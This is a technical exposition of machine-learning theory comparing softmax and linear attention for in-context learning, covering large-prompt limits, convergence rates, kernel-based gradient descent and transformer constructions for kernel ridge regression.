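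To first order, the weight of input coordinate $j$ in the prediction for task $t$ is $\sum_h\mu_{t,h}\,\omega_{h,j}$, where the value scales $\mu_{t,h}$ for each task sum to zero over the heads. With two heads, each task's scales must be a multiple of $(1,-1)$, so the two tasks must weight the coordinates in the same proportions. Three heads suffice because they allow two independent patterns of scales, one for each task.

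He et al. expect superposition whenever the number of heads is more than two but less than twice the number of tasks. By the same count, $N$ tasks whose sets of relevant coordinates are linearly independent need at least $N+1$ heads for $N$ separate gradient steps. Three such tasks would therefore need at least four heads for separate steps, but the proposed range also includes three heads.

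## When softmax attention turns into linear attention

Two opposite heads approximate a gradient step because their scales are small enough for the exponential to be nearly linear. If the inputs are Gaussian and the prompt is very long, a single softmax head can compute a linear function at any scale. Boursier and Boyer (2026) used this fact in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* to extend proofs about linear attention to softmax attention.

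### A prompt as a distribution

Attention without position information ignores the order of the examples, so Boursier and Boyer treat a prompt as a probability distribution over tokens. A finite prompt puts probability $1/n$ on each of its tokens. If the tokens are independent draws from some fixed distribution, the head's output approaches a limit as $n$ grows, in which expectations replace the sums over examples:

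$$\hat y_\infty(q)=\mu\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\omega\,x\cdot q}\,y\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\omega\,x\cdot q}\big]} .$$

For standard Gaussian inputs, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, completing the square gives this limit exactly:

$$-\tfrac12|x|^2+\omega\,x\cdot q=-\tfrac12|x-\omega q|^2+\tfrac12\omega^2|q|^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every input, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. What remains is the shifted Gaussian behind the earlier error formula, with the original spread and its centre at $\omega q$. If the labels are $f(x)$ plus independent noise with mean zero, the noise averages out and the output is

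$$\hat y_\infty(q)=\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(\omega q+z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector. For a linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x$ this equals $\mu\omega\,(w\cdot q)$, so a value scale of $\mu=1/\omega$ makes the prediction exactly right. Linear attention has the limit $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[(x\cdot q)(w\cdot x)]=\eta\,(w\cdot q)$. The two heads therefore compute the same function whenever $\mu\omega=\eta$.

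Boursier and Boyer state this for general Gaussian tokens, in a lemma they credit to Castin and colleagues. Suppose the tokens have mean $m$ and covariance $\Gamma$, $V$ is the value matrix, and $U$ is the product of the key and query matrices. In the limit, softmax attention maps a query token $q$ to $Vm+V\Gamma Uq$. Linear attention, with its sum divided by $n$, maps it to $V(\Gamma+mm^\top)Uq$. The two outputs are equal when the mean is zero.

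Other papers use the same limit for different problems. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) analyses a softmax head that learns to approximate one token in the prompt as a combination of the prompt's tokens. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) extends a result about linear heads to softmax heads.

### Nonlinear functions

The formula $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(\omega q+z)]$ also holds for nonlinear $f$. Unless $\omega=1$, the head averages $f$ around $\omega q$ instead of the query $q$. Whatever the value of $\omega$, the average covers the full spread of the inputs.

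A cosine shows the effect. Let $f(x)=\cos(c\,u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is a vector of length one and $c$ is the frequency. The head's output is then

$$\mu\,e^{-c^2/2}\cos(c\,\omega\,u\cdot q).$$

Only $\omega=1$ gives the right frequency. With $\omega=\mu=1$, the head multiplies the function by 0.61 for $c=1$, by 0.14 for $c=2$ and by 0.01 for $c=3$. A larger value scale can undo the shrinkage for one frequency, but not for tasks that mix several frequencies.

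Linear attention fails differently on these tasks because its output is always linear in the query. For Gaussian inputs, the output $\mathbb{E}[(x\cdot q)f(x)]$ equals the dot product of $q$ with the average gradient of $f$, which is zero for the cosine. Whether the two kinds of attention are equivalent therefore depends on the labels as well as the inputs.

A single softmax head can recover one class of nonlinear functions from Gaussian inputs, those satisfying $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$ for every positive $c$, such as a ReLU function without an intercept. For these functions, setting $\mu=1/\omega$ makes the output $\mathbb{E}[f(q+z/\omega)]$, an average of $f$ around $q$ over a window that narrows as $\omega$ grows. But large values of $\omega$ require extremely long prompts.

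### Why input length matters

On the unit sphere, raising $\omega$ narrows the window for every function, but with Gaussian inputs it only moves the window's centre outward. The difference comes from the factor $e^{\omega|x|^2/2}$, which multiplies the bell curve $e^{-\omega|x-q|^2/2}$ and favours long inputs. On the sphere, this factor is the same for every example and has no effect. With Gaussian inputs, it cancels the $|x|^2$ part of the bell curve's exponent, so the window's width doesn't depend on $\omega$.

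Only the examples need equal lengths. A longer query multiplies all the scores by the same factor, which has the same effect as a larger $\omega$.

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the unit-length case as a model of transformers that normalize their vectors before attention. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, the window contains about $n\,\omega^{-(d-1)/2}$ examples, up to a constant. If $\omega$ grows with $n$ but more slowly than $n^{2/(d-1)}$, the window shrinks while the number of examples in it grows, so the head computes a local average. If $\omega$ grows faster than $n^{2/(d-1)}$, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest example. In five dimensions, the boundary is of order $\sqrt n$.

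### How long the prompt has to be

With Gaussian inputs, a larger scale moves the centre of the window to a region with fewer examples. The earlier approximation $\sum_i a_i^2\approx e^{\omega^2|q|^2}/n$ implies that the head's average is about as noisy as an equally weighted average of $n\,e^{-\omega^2|q|^2}$ examples. For a query of typical length in five dimensions, matching the noise of an equally weighted average of 100 examples takes about 350 examples at $\omega=0.5$, 15,000 at $\omega=1$ and 50 billion at $\omega=2$.

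The approximation fails when $\omega$ is large. The window's centre lies at distance $\omega|q|$ from the origin in the query's direction, but the most extreme of $n$ Gaussian inputs reaches only about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ in that direction. For 1,000 examples this limit is about 3.7, and $\omega|q|$ exceeds it for a typical five-dimensional query once $\omega$ is above 1.7. Most of the weight then goes to the few examples farthest in the query's direction, which need not be close to the query.

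*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) also finds a threshold of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ for independent Gaussian scores. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain that the threshold depends on how many examples have scores close to the highest one, so other models of the scores give different thresholds, up to $(\log n)^2$.

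Boursier and Boyer prove that the finite-prompt output approaches the limit for any centred distribution whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. They bound the expected squared gap by a constant times $\log n/n^{c}$, where $c$ falls as the scale rises. The bound is far too weak to be useful for real prompts. At $\omega=0.5$, the exponent in its slowest-decaying term is at most $1/48$, so the logarithm keeps this term growing until $n$ is at least about $7\times10^{20}$.

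The true gap is much smaller on the regression task. For Gaussian inputs, linear labels and $\omega$ below about 0.71, a direct calculation shows that the average squared gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For larger $\omega$, the average over queries converges more slowly because rare queries with large norms dominate it.

In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) independently studied convergence when the queries come from the prompt itself. For queries within a fixed distance of the origin, they bounded the error by a constant over $\sqrt n$, but the constant grows exponentially with the square of that distance. They therefore also studied averages of the outputs over all the prompt's tokens, and proved a slower rate with more useful constants for these averages.

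This slower rate depends on what they call the attention horizon $H$, which measures the size of the key-query matrix relative to the spread of the tokens. For standard Gaussian tokens it equals $\omega$. Bohbot and colleagues predict that the error for Gaussian tokens falls like $n^{-\beta}$ with

$$\beta=\frac{1}{2(1+H^2)},$$

and simulations in four dimensions agreed with this over a wide range of horizons. Halving the error takes about six times as many tokens at $H=0.5$ and about 1,000 times as many at $H=2$. Their theorem for general distributions has $32H^2$ in place of $H^2$, so it guarantees much less. In the limit of infinite $H$, they prove for one-dimensional Gaussian tokens that the error falls only like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

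The same slowdown appeared in BigBird, a pretrained language model, when each query could attend only to a random sample of tokens. BigBird sorted scientific papers into 11 categories with 86.4% accuracy using full attention and 84.5% using about a quarter of the tokens. Doubling the sample added only 0.7 percentage points. Documents with larger horizons needed more tokens. This experiment supports the claim about convergence rates, but it does not show that the limit is linear, because text tokens are not Gaussian.

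### Carrying training results over

To transfer a proof about training, Boursier and Boyer need both the outputs and the gradients to converge. They prove a similar bound for the gradients and then compare two runs of gradient flow from the same starting weights, one trained on prompts of length $n$ and the other on infinitely long prompts.

Suppose the infinite-prompt weights stay bounded and the loss and tokens meet some regularity conditions. Then, for any tolerance $\epsilon$, the finite-prompt run ends with a loss at most $\epsilon$ above the final loss of the infinite-prompt run if $n$ is large enough. The proof considers a time when infinite-prompt training has nearly converged. Because the gradients are close, the finite-prompt weights are still near the infinite-prompt weights at that time if $n$ is large, so the finite-prompt loss is nearly as low. Gradient flow never raises the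 loss, so it stays low afterwards.

This argument gives no usable value for $n$, because the gap between the two runs may grow exponentially with training time, and a smaller tolerance requires longer training.

Boursier and Boyer apply the theorem to noiseless linear tasks whose inputs are Gaussian with any invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett had already analysed linear attention on these tasks, and their argument also works for infinite prompts. With small starting weights of a particular form, the infinite-prompt run converges to

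$$M=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}}{\tau},\qquad \mu=\tau,\qquad \tau=\big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-2}\big)^{1/4}.$$

The average input under the softmax weights is $\Sigma Mq=q/\tau$, and multiplying by $\mu$ gives the correct prediction $w\cdot q$. A softmax head can therefore get as close to zero error as desired if it is trained on long enough prompts.

Chen and colleagues had proved a more precise result for softmax attention, which gives convergence rates and covers several heads, but only for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. In that case $M$ stays a multiple of the identity throughout training. Boursier and Boyer avoid tracking a changing matrix through the softmax by using the existing proof for linear attention.

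Their theorem controls the loss but not the final weights. With infinite prompts and uncorrelated inputs, every pair of scales with $\mu\omega=1$ has zero error, and the starting weights determine which pair training reaches. In five dimensions, the formula above gives $\omega=5^{-1/4}\approx0.67$. With finite prompts, the error depends on $\omega$ as well as on the product $\mu\omega$. For very long prompts, the formula of Cui and colleagues gives an error of about $3{,}200/n$ at $\omega=0.67$, compared with $19/n$ at the best scale, $\omega=0.35$. A finite-prompt run should therefore first approach the infinite-prompt solution and then drift slowly toward a smaller $\omega$. This is consistent with Boursier and Boyer's result, which shows only that the finite-prompt weights come close to the infinite-prompt solution at a suitably chosen time.

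### Experiments with linear regression

The experiments used the same tasks as He and colleagues, with $d=5$ and noise variance 0.1. For each prompt length, Boursier and Boyer trained one softmax head and one linear-attention head for 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, then tested both on prompts of that length. The linear head divided its sum by $n$. Both heads started from ordinary random weights, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

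Linear attention had lower error than softmax attention at every prompt length tested, but the gap shrank as the prompts got longer, and both errors approached the noise level. When a softmax head and a linear head started from identical weights and were trained on the same data, their outputs, gradients and training paths also became more similar with longer prompts.

For the best weights and long prompts, the excess error (the error above the noise level) is about $6.5/n$ for linear attention and $21/n$ for a single softmax head. At $n=1000$ these are 0.0065 and 0.021. The difference between them vanishes as $n$ grows, but the softmax head's excess error remains about three times as large. Linear attention's excess error is about 13 times that of ridge regression, which is roughly $0.5/n$. Boursier and Boyer describe both heads as converging to the Bayes-optimal predictor, which is true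 of their errors in the limit but leaves out these constant factors. A softmax layer with two heads would do about as well as linear attention here.

They repeated the experiments with the same correlated inputs as He and colleagues. The results were similar, but the error fell more slowly with prompt length and the training paths were more erratic. Softmax training was more stable than linear-attention training, which sometimes failed from a particular random start and had to be repeated.

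### The conditions, and the adaptive window

The equivalence for regression rests on four conditions:

- **Gaussian tokens.** The inputs and labels must be jointly Gaussian with mean zero. If the inputs have a nonzero mean $m$, a softmax head with $\mu=1/\omega$ adds an unwanted $w\cdot m/\omega$ to its prediction. Two opposite heads cancel this term.
- **A linear target.** Given Gaussian inputs, the tokens are jointly Gaussian only if the label is a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise.
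- **Bounded weights.** The scales must not grow with the prompt, because at large enough scales a few examples dominate the average.
- **A long prompt.** The number of examples must be large compared with $e^{\omega^2|q|^2}$ for typical queries.

The condition on the weights is compatible with the theorem of Collins and colleagues, in which the best $\omega$ grows with $n$, because the two results take different limits. Boursier and Boyer compare heads whose weights stay bounded as the prompt grows, while Collins and colleagues choose a new best $\omega$ for each prompt length. That $\omega$ grows at most like $n^{2/(d+2)}$, which is below the nearest-neighbour threshold of Bruno and colleagues, so the head still averages over more and more examples as $n$ grows.

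The best scale $\omega$ also depends on the input distribution. With the fixed $\mu=1$ and random intercepts of Collins and colleagues, and inputs on the unit sphere, $\omega$ must increase without limit as the prompt grows for a head to recover the slope of an affine function. If the same affine tasks have standard Gaussian inputs, the output for $f(x)=s\,(w\cdot x)+b$ is $b+\omega s\,(w\cdot q)$, which is exactly right at $\omega=1$. The best scale then approaches one as the prompt grows.

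### Selecting relevant tokens

Softmax should do best on tasks like selecting a few relevant tokens from a long prompt. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) studied a task whose label depends on only one of the prompt's $n$ tokens. The tokens are Gaussian vectors, and in one version the relevant token is the one whose dot product with a hidden direction is largest. The label is that token's dot product with a second hidden direction.

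Both directions are the same for all prompts, so the model learns them in training. Only the position of the relevant token changes between prompts. The model does not have to infer a new function from each prompt, so the task is closer to retrieval than to in-context regression.

Softmax attention can solve this version exactly in the limit of an infinite scale, because it then puts all the weight on the token with the highest score. Linear attention, here with weights equal to one plus the score, cannot suppress the other tokens enough. As a fraction of the label variance, its lowest error within the family of solutions they analyse is

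$$1-\frac{1+F(n)^2}{n},$$

where $F(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard Gaussian numbers. This is 0.34 for two tokens, 0.66 for 10 and 0.93 for 100, and it approaches the error of always predicting zero.

The result is consistent with the equivalence because the softmax scale can grow without bound. At any fixed scale, the weight on the relevant token goes to zero as the prompt grows, and softmax attention also fails. It can select one token from a longer prompt only if the scale exceeds the threshold of order $\sqrt{\log n}$.

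In another version of the task, the relevant token stands out because its average is shifted along the hidden direction. Both kinds of attention improve as the squared shift $\nu$ grows, but softmax attention's error falls exponentially in $\nu$ while linear attention's falls only like $n/\nu$. (The paper's own approximation for large $\nu$ has $n/(n-1)$ in place of $n$, which doesn't match its exact formula for prompts of more than two tokens.)

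Normalization explains only part of the softmax advantage. When the relevant token cannot be identified and the prompt is equally likely to have one, two or three tokens, the best softmax error is 0.39 and the best linear-attention error is 0.50. Dividing the linear weights by the number of tokens would remove this difference. Duranthon and colleagues also tested a normalized function that grows only linearly for large scores. Its error was between those of linear and softmax attention, and the gap with softmax grew with prompt length. Retrieval therefore depends on how fast the function grows at high scores as well as on its slope near zero. On linear regression, by contrast, He and colleagues found that replacing the exponential made little difference.

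These comparisons assume unlimited training data. When the number of training prompts was limited and each had three tokens, softmax attention still had lower error than linear attention in every setting tested, but it no longer matched the best possible predictor. The theory behind these curves uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but its predictions closely matched simulations.

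Selection can also matter at a fixed scale if the tokens form clusters. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, extend the infinite-prompt formula to this case. For clusters with identity covariance, centres $m_k$ and proportions $\pi_k$, the average input under the softmax weights is

$$\omega q+\sum_k\alpha_k(q)\,m_k,\qquad \alpha_k(q)\propto\pi_k\,e^{\omega\,m_k\cdot q}.$$

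The first term is the linear map from the single-Gaussian case. The second depends on the query through the weights $\alpha_k$, which are larger for clusters in the query's direction. For example, if two equally common clusters are centred at 3 and −3 on a line and $\omega=0.5$, a query at 3 gives the cluster at 3 about 8,000 times as much weight as the other. Linear attention combines the clusters' contributions in the proportions $\pi_k$, whatever the query.

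Gabet and colleagues show that this difference is decisive for denoising, where the model has to recover a point from a noisy copy. The best estimate moves the noisy point toward the centre of the cluster it probably came from. For two clusters with centres at equal distances from the origin, two softmax heads compute this estimate exactly, while linear attention has a higher error with any number of layers. With residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, one set of softmax weights also works for new cluster centres and proportions that the model must infer from the prompt. Gabet and colleagues prove that these softmax weights exist, but not that training finds them. In their denoising experiment, which used one fixed pair of clusters, gradient descent came close to the best estimate.

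## What deeper softmax transformers can be built to compute

A single attention layer computes its prediction from the original labels. In a deeper network, later layers can correct the errors that earlier layers left, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction for linear attention. The same idea works with a kernel in place of the dot product, and kernel smoothing is then the first step of a form of gradient descent.

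### Gradient descent on a function

Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights of a model. Functional gradient descent changes the predicted function $f$ directly. It needs a kernel $k(x,x')$, a symmetric measure of similarity whose matrix of values on any set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\omega|x-x'|^2/2}$ is an example. For squared error on the prompt, each step adds a copy of the kernel centred at every example, scaled by the current error there:

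$$f_{t+1}(x)=f_t(x)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big)\,k(x,x_i).$$

With $k(x,x')=x\cdot x'$, this is gradient descent on a linear model. If the procedure starts from $f_0=0$, the first step gives

$$f_1(x)=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,k(x,x_i),$$

a kernel-weighted sum of the labels. Dividing by $\sum_j k(x,x_j)$ turns it into a kernel smoother multiplied by $\eta$, which is what a softmax head computes on inputs of equal length. For one layer, "kernel smoother" and "normalized step of functional gradient descent" are two names for the same arithmetic. They come apart only at the second step, which smooths the remaining errors instead of the labels.

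Two examples are enough to see the difference. Suppose their kernel matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and their labels are 1 and 0. Write the prediction as $f(x)=w_1k(x,x_1)+w_2k(x,x_2)$. At each step, divide the error on each example by the sum of its row in $K$, which is 1.5 for both, and add the result to that example's coefficient.

| Step | Coefficients | Fitted values | Remaining errors |
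|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, −0.33) |
| 2 | (0.89, −0.22) | (0.78, 0.22) | (0.22, −0.22) |
| 3 | (1.04, −0.37) | (0.85, 0.15) | (0.15, −0.15) |
| Limit | (1.33, −0.67) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The fitted values after step 1 are those of a kernel smoother. The smoother predicts 0.33 at the second example, even though the label there is 0, because it also gives weight to the first example's label. Step 2 reduces this error by giving the second example a negative coefficient. A single smoother can't do that, since an example with label 0 adds nothing to its weighted sum. After step 1, each step multiplies the errors by 2/3, so reducing them a hundredfold takes about 11 more steps.

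### When the attention kernel matches the task

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, showed how to run this procedure in a stack of attention layers. They replace the softmax with a kernel, so example $i$ gets weight $k(x_i,q)$, which is not divided by the sum of the weights. The rest works as in the linear construction, with one step per layer.

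The construction works for any kernel, but some kernels suit a given task better than others. Suppose the task functions come from a Gaussian process with kernel $k$, meaning that the labels at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariances given by $k$. If the labels are noiseless, the Bayes-optimal prediction is

$$k(q)^\top K^{-1}y,$$

where $k(q)$ lists the kernel values between the query and the examples. Functional gradient descent with the same $k$ converges to this formula as the number of layers grows. The best attention function is therefore the one that matches the correlations between the labels. Linear attention is right for linear functions for this reason, and there is no general reason for it to be right elsewhere.

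The printed proof has a small error. It allows any step size below the largest eigenvalue of $K$, but convergence requires one below two divided by that eigenvalue. In the two-point example, the largest eigenvalue is 1.5, so a step size of 1.4 meets the printed condition, but the errors grow without limit.

Cheng and colleagues tested the matching rule by training small attention-only transformers on inputs from the unit sphere. The labels came from Gaussian processes with a linear, ReLU or exponential ($e^{x\cdot x'}$) kernel. Among the attention functions other than softmax, the one that matched the labels generally had the lowest error. But on labels from the exponential kernel, softmax beat the matching exponential attention in three-layer networks given at least six examples. With 14 examples, the gap nearly vanished at six or more layers. With six examples, exponential attention was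 the most accurate once the network had five layers.

Several heads can combine kernels, because a sum of kernels is also a kernel. In another experiment, a layer with one linear and one exponential head matched the better single-head model when the labels were generated with either kernel alone. It beat both single-head models when the labels depended linearly on two coordinates and through an exponential kernel on three others. Cheng and colleagues say that one such transformer can be near-optimal without prior knowledge of the data distribution. But they retrained the weights for every dataset, so the experiment shows that the architecture is flexible but doesn't show that a trained network can identify the right kernel from its prompt.

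### Why softmax falls outside the exact result

Softmax attention divides every row of kernel values by its own sum. The resulting matrix is generally not symmetric, so softmax isn't a kernel and the convergence proof doesn't cover it. With softmax in place of the kernel, the same stack of layers computes

$$f_{t+1}(x)=f_t(x)+\eta\,\frac{\sum_i\big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big)\,k(x,x_i)}{\sum_j k(x,x_j)} .$$

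Cheng and colleagues call this very similar to functional gradient descent, with the denominator as the only difference. The denominator changes where the procedure ends up, though. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of row sums of $K$, adding up the steps gives the limit

$$f_\infty(q)=\frac{k(q)^\top K^{-1}D\,y}{\sum_j k(q,x_j)} .$$

The softmax stack's limiting prediction equals the labels at the examples, as the Bayes-optimal prediction does, but the two differ between and beyond the examples. In the two-point case with a Gaussian kernel, the Bayes-optimal prediction halfway between the points is 0.56, while the softmax stack converges to 0.50. Far beyond the first point, on the side away from the second, the Bayes-optimal prediction returns to zero, while the softmax stack's prediction approaches 2.

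The two rules treat the average label differently. In the limit, the softmax stack's weights on the labels always sum to one, so adding a constant to every label adds the same constant to the prediction. This helps when tasks have an arbitrary intercept. But the Gaussian processes in these experiments have mean zero, so the optimal rule shrinks its predictions toward zero where examples are scarce.

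This may partly explain why softmax did relatively poorly with six examples. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax needs fewer steps than functional gradient descent but uses the data less efficiently. The formula above supports the second half of the conjecture, but it doesn't account for the fact that their trained layers also changed the inputs from layer to layer.

Normalization also helps a network with frozen weights. The largest eigenvalue of $K$ tends to grow with the number of examples, so a step size that is safe for short prompts can diverge on long ones. This divergence in deep networks is the counterpart of the failure that He and colleagues observed when they gave linear attention longer prompts than it had trained on. With normalization, the largest eigenvalue of $D^{-1}K$ is one for every prompt, and a step size of one is always safe.

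### A step size that depends on the query

The denominator can also be interpreted as part of the learning rate. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) developed this interpretation in *Softmax > Linear* for classification, where a model outputs a probability for each of $C$ classes and is trained on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class.

A gradient step on this loss is as simple as in regression if it starts from zero. At that point every class has probability $1/C$, so example $i$ pushes up the score of its own class and pushes all scores down equally. The equal push has no effect on the final probabilities. What remains is a kernel-weighted vote, in which class $c$ gets the score

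$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}k(x_i,q).$$

For inputs of length one and a Gaussian kernel, a softmax head produces the same scores except that the constant $\eta$ becomes

$$\eta(q)=\frac{\mu\,n}{\sum_j k(x_j,q)} .$$

The rate is low when the query has many examples nearby and high when it has few. Dragutinović and colleagues call it a context-adaptive learning rate. Equivalently, the head computes each class's share of the attention and multiplies it by $\mu$, which is kernel smoothing applied to class labels. An ordinary gradient step uses the same rate for all queries, so the gradient interpretation fits less closely here than for linear attention.

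The adaptive rate affects how confident the model is. Suppose there are five classes, and only the examples near the query have much weight. The table shows the probability of class A. The constant-rate step adds one to a class's score for each neighbour, and the softmax head has $\mu=5$.

| Neighbours of the query | Constant rate | Softmax head |
|---|---|---|
| 5, all in class A | 0.97 | 0.97 |
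| 20, with 12 in class A and 8 in class B | 0.98 | 0.66 |

With a constant rate, a crowded neighbourhood whose points disagree produces as much confidence as one whose points all agree, whereas the softmax head produces high confidence only when the points agree.

The experiments used a single head without feed-forward layers. Each prompt had its own set of five random class vectors on the unit sphere, and every input belonged to the class of the nearest one. The prompt showed 100 labelled inputs, 20 per class, but not the class vectors. For five-dimensional inputs, Dragutinović and colleagues searched for the values of $\omega$ and $\mu$ that minimized the formula's loss, and compared its outputs with those of a trained head on 512 new prompts. On each prompt, the formula and the head had almost exactly the same loss, probability of the correct class and prediction entropy. They also responded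 similarly to small changes in the query. The learned matrices resembled those in the construction, which is stronger evidence than matching outputs alone. In ten dimensions the match was slightly worse, and the researchers suspect that training had not finished.

Heads more often learned to copy the nearby labels, but some attended to the examples farthest from the query and lowered the scores of their classes. Dragutinović and colleagues call this strategy elimination. It resembles the negative head in the opposite pairs of He and colleagues. Elimination isn't a gradient step with a Gaussian kernel, because the weight $e^{-|\omega|\,x\cdot q}$ grows with distance, and a kernel can't make every input least similar to itself.

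To separate the two advantages of softmax over linear attention, an experiment compared a trained softmax head with two restricted versions. The first kept the adaptive rate but had a fixed, poorly chosen window, and it gained little from that rate. The second was a constant-rate kernel step with the best window, and it was about as accurate as the full head but had a higher loss.

The accuracy is equal because the rate multiplies every class's score by the same positive number, which leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged. Normalization can improve the probabilities in such a layer, but any gain in accuracy has to come from the window.

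How much the adaptive rate helps also depends on how the prompts are made. Every class contributes 20 examples, however small its region of the sphere, so crowded regions are usually places where several small classes meet. In two dimensions, the best constant rate for queries in the most crowded parts of prompts was far from the best constant rate for queries in the emptiest parts. If the examples were spread evenly, the denominator would vary less from query to query, and a constant rate would perform closer to the adaptive one.

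### Solving kernel ridge regression with standard layers

Standard transformers alternate attention with feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each token separately and can undo the effect of the softmax denominator. In *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) used these layers to build a softmax transformer with a guaranteed bound on its error. They credit the view of softmax attention as kernel gradient descent with an adaptive rate to Cheng and colleagues and to Sander and Peyré's *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2024). Earlier convergence guarantees in this line of work had required replacing the softmax with a kernel.

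The target is kernel ridge regression, which fits the labels while penalizing functions that vary too sharply. Its prediction is $\sum_i w_i\,k(x_i,q)$, with coefficients that solve

$$(K+\lambda I)\,w=y .$$

If the functions come from a Gaussian process with kernel $k$ and the labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$, setting $\lambda=\sigma^2$ gives the Bayes-optimal predictor.

The transformer solves this system by preconditioned Richardson iteration, which repeatedly adds a multiple of the remaining error to $w$ after dividing each entry by its row sum:

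$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\big(D^{-1}y-D^{-1}Kw-\lambda D^{-1}w\big).$$

With $\lambda=0$ and $\eta=1$, this is the procedure in the two-point table. Each example's token stores its current coefficient $w_i$. With a Gaussian kernel, the softmax attention weights are the entries of $D^{-1}K$, so a head whose values are the coefficients computes $D^{-1}Kw$ in one pass. The tokens also contain each input's squared length, so the scores can equal $-\omega|x_i-x_j|^2/2$ exactly. This removes the bias toward long inputs that a plain dot product has.

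The other two terms require the row sums themselves, which softmax attention uses internally but doesn't output. Yan and colleagues recover them by adding a dummy token whose score is always zero. Its attention weight in row $i$ is

$$c_i=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j k(x_i,x_j)},$$

and $c_i/(1-c_i)$ is the reciprocal of the row sum. In the two-point example the dummy token gets a weight of $1/2.5=0.4$, and $0.4/0.6=0.67=1/1.5$, as required.

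The MLPs do the remaining arithmetic. A network built from ReLU units computes functions made of straight pieces, so it can only approximate the division and the products. For products, the construction uses the identity

$$ab=\tfrac14\big[(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2\big],$$

which reduces multiplication to squaring. Approximating a square by $m$ straight pieces leaves an error proportional to $1/m^2$, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy requires ten times the width.

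A final attention pass and another product compute the query's prediction without the softmax denominator. This prediction approximates true kernel ridge regression, whereas the attention-only softmax stack converges to a different function.

The theorem of Yan and colleagues holds for inputs and labels of bounded size. If $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the number of examples $n$ ($\lambda=\lambda_0n$ with $\lambda_0$ fixed), a transformer with depth of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and MLP width of order $\sqrt{n/\varepsilon}$ has prediction error at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, where the constant doesn't depend on $n$. Each iteration takes two transformer blocks (an attention layer followed by an MLP), and preparation and readout take five more.

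*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026), by Kang, Lee and Cheng, independently connects softmax normalization to the same iteration. By Yan and colleagues' account, it changes the architecture so that layers can access the attention denominators and divide by them exactly. Each layer then performs one Richardson step without approximation error. This construction is simpler than Yan and colleagues' own, which needs the dummy token and the wide MLPs because it keeps the standard transformer architecture.

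### Why longer prompts need more layers

The guarantee of logarithmic depth assumes that the regularization strength $\lambda$ grows with prompt length. This is statistically unusual because the penalty then stays equally strong relative to the data as examples are added, so the fitted function remains biased. The Bayes-optimal choice is a fixed $\lambda=\sigma^2$.

The speed of the iteration depends on the smallest eigenvalue of $D^{-1}(K+\lambda I)$. Kernel matrices of smooth kernels have eigenvalues very close to zero, since nearby examples have nearly identical rows. In those directions only the term $\lambda D^{-1}$ moves the coefficients toward their solution. A row sum of the Gaussian kernel is at most $n$, so this term is at least $\lambda/n$, and each iteration reduces the error by a factor of at most

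$$1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{n},$$

apart from the errors of the MLP arithmetic. Halving the error can therefore take a number of iterations proportional to $n/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ proportional to $n$ that number is constant. With $\lambda$ fixed it grows with the prompt, and the sufficient depth becomes of order $n\log(n/\varepsilon)$. The sufficient width grows like $n^{11/4}/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

These bounds are very large for realistic values. Yan and colleagues trained their own 12-layer transformers with 40 examples and a noise level of $\sigma=0.05$, and at those settings the theorem allows about 74,000 iterations per hundredfold reduction in error.

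But the theorem has to cover the worst possible labels. Convergence is slow in directions where labels change sharply between neighbouring examples. Smooth functions vary very little in this way, so a few steps can already give a good prediction. The bound shows why longer prompts can require more depth, but it does not determine how much a typical task needs.

Dividing by the row sums doesn't shorten the computation either. Yan and colleagues ran the iteration with and without it and needed similar numbers of steps at every prompt length they tried. The division did keep the range of safe step sizes nearly constant as prompts grew, whereas the range shrank considerably without it.

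### Fitting a polynomial around the query

Kernel ridge regression fits one function to all the examples in the prompt. Fitting only those near the query takes less computation. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that does this, and its error falls at the best possible rate as the number of examples grows.

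A kernel smoother fits a constant to the labels near the query $q$. A local polynomial estimator fits a polynomial in $x-q$ by least squares, with kernel weights on the examples, and predicts the polynomial's value at $q$. A straight-line fit removes the error a kernel smoother makes when the function slopes and most of the examples lie on one side of the query. Higher-degree fits also account for curvature.

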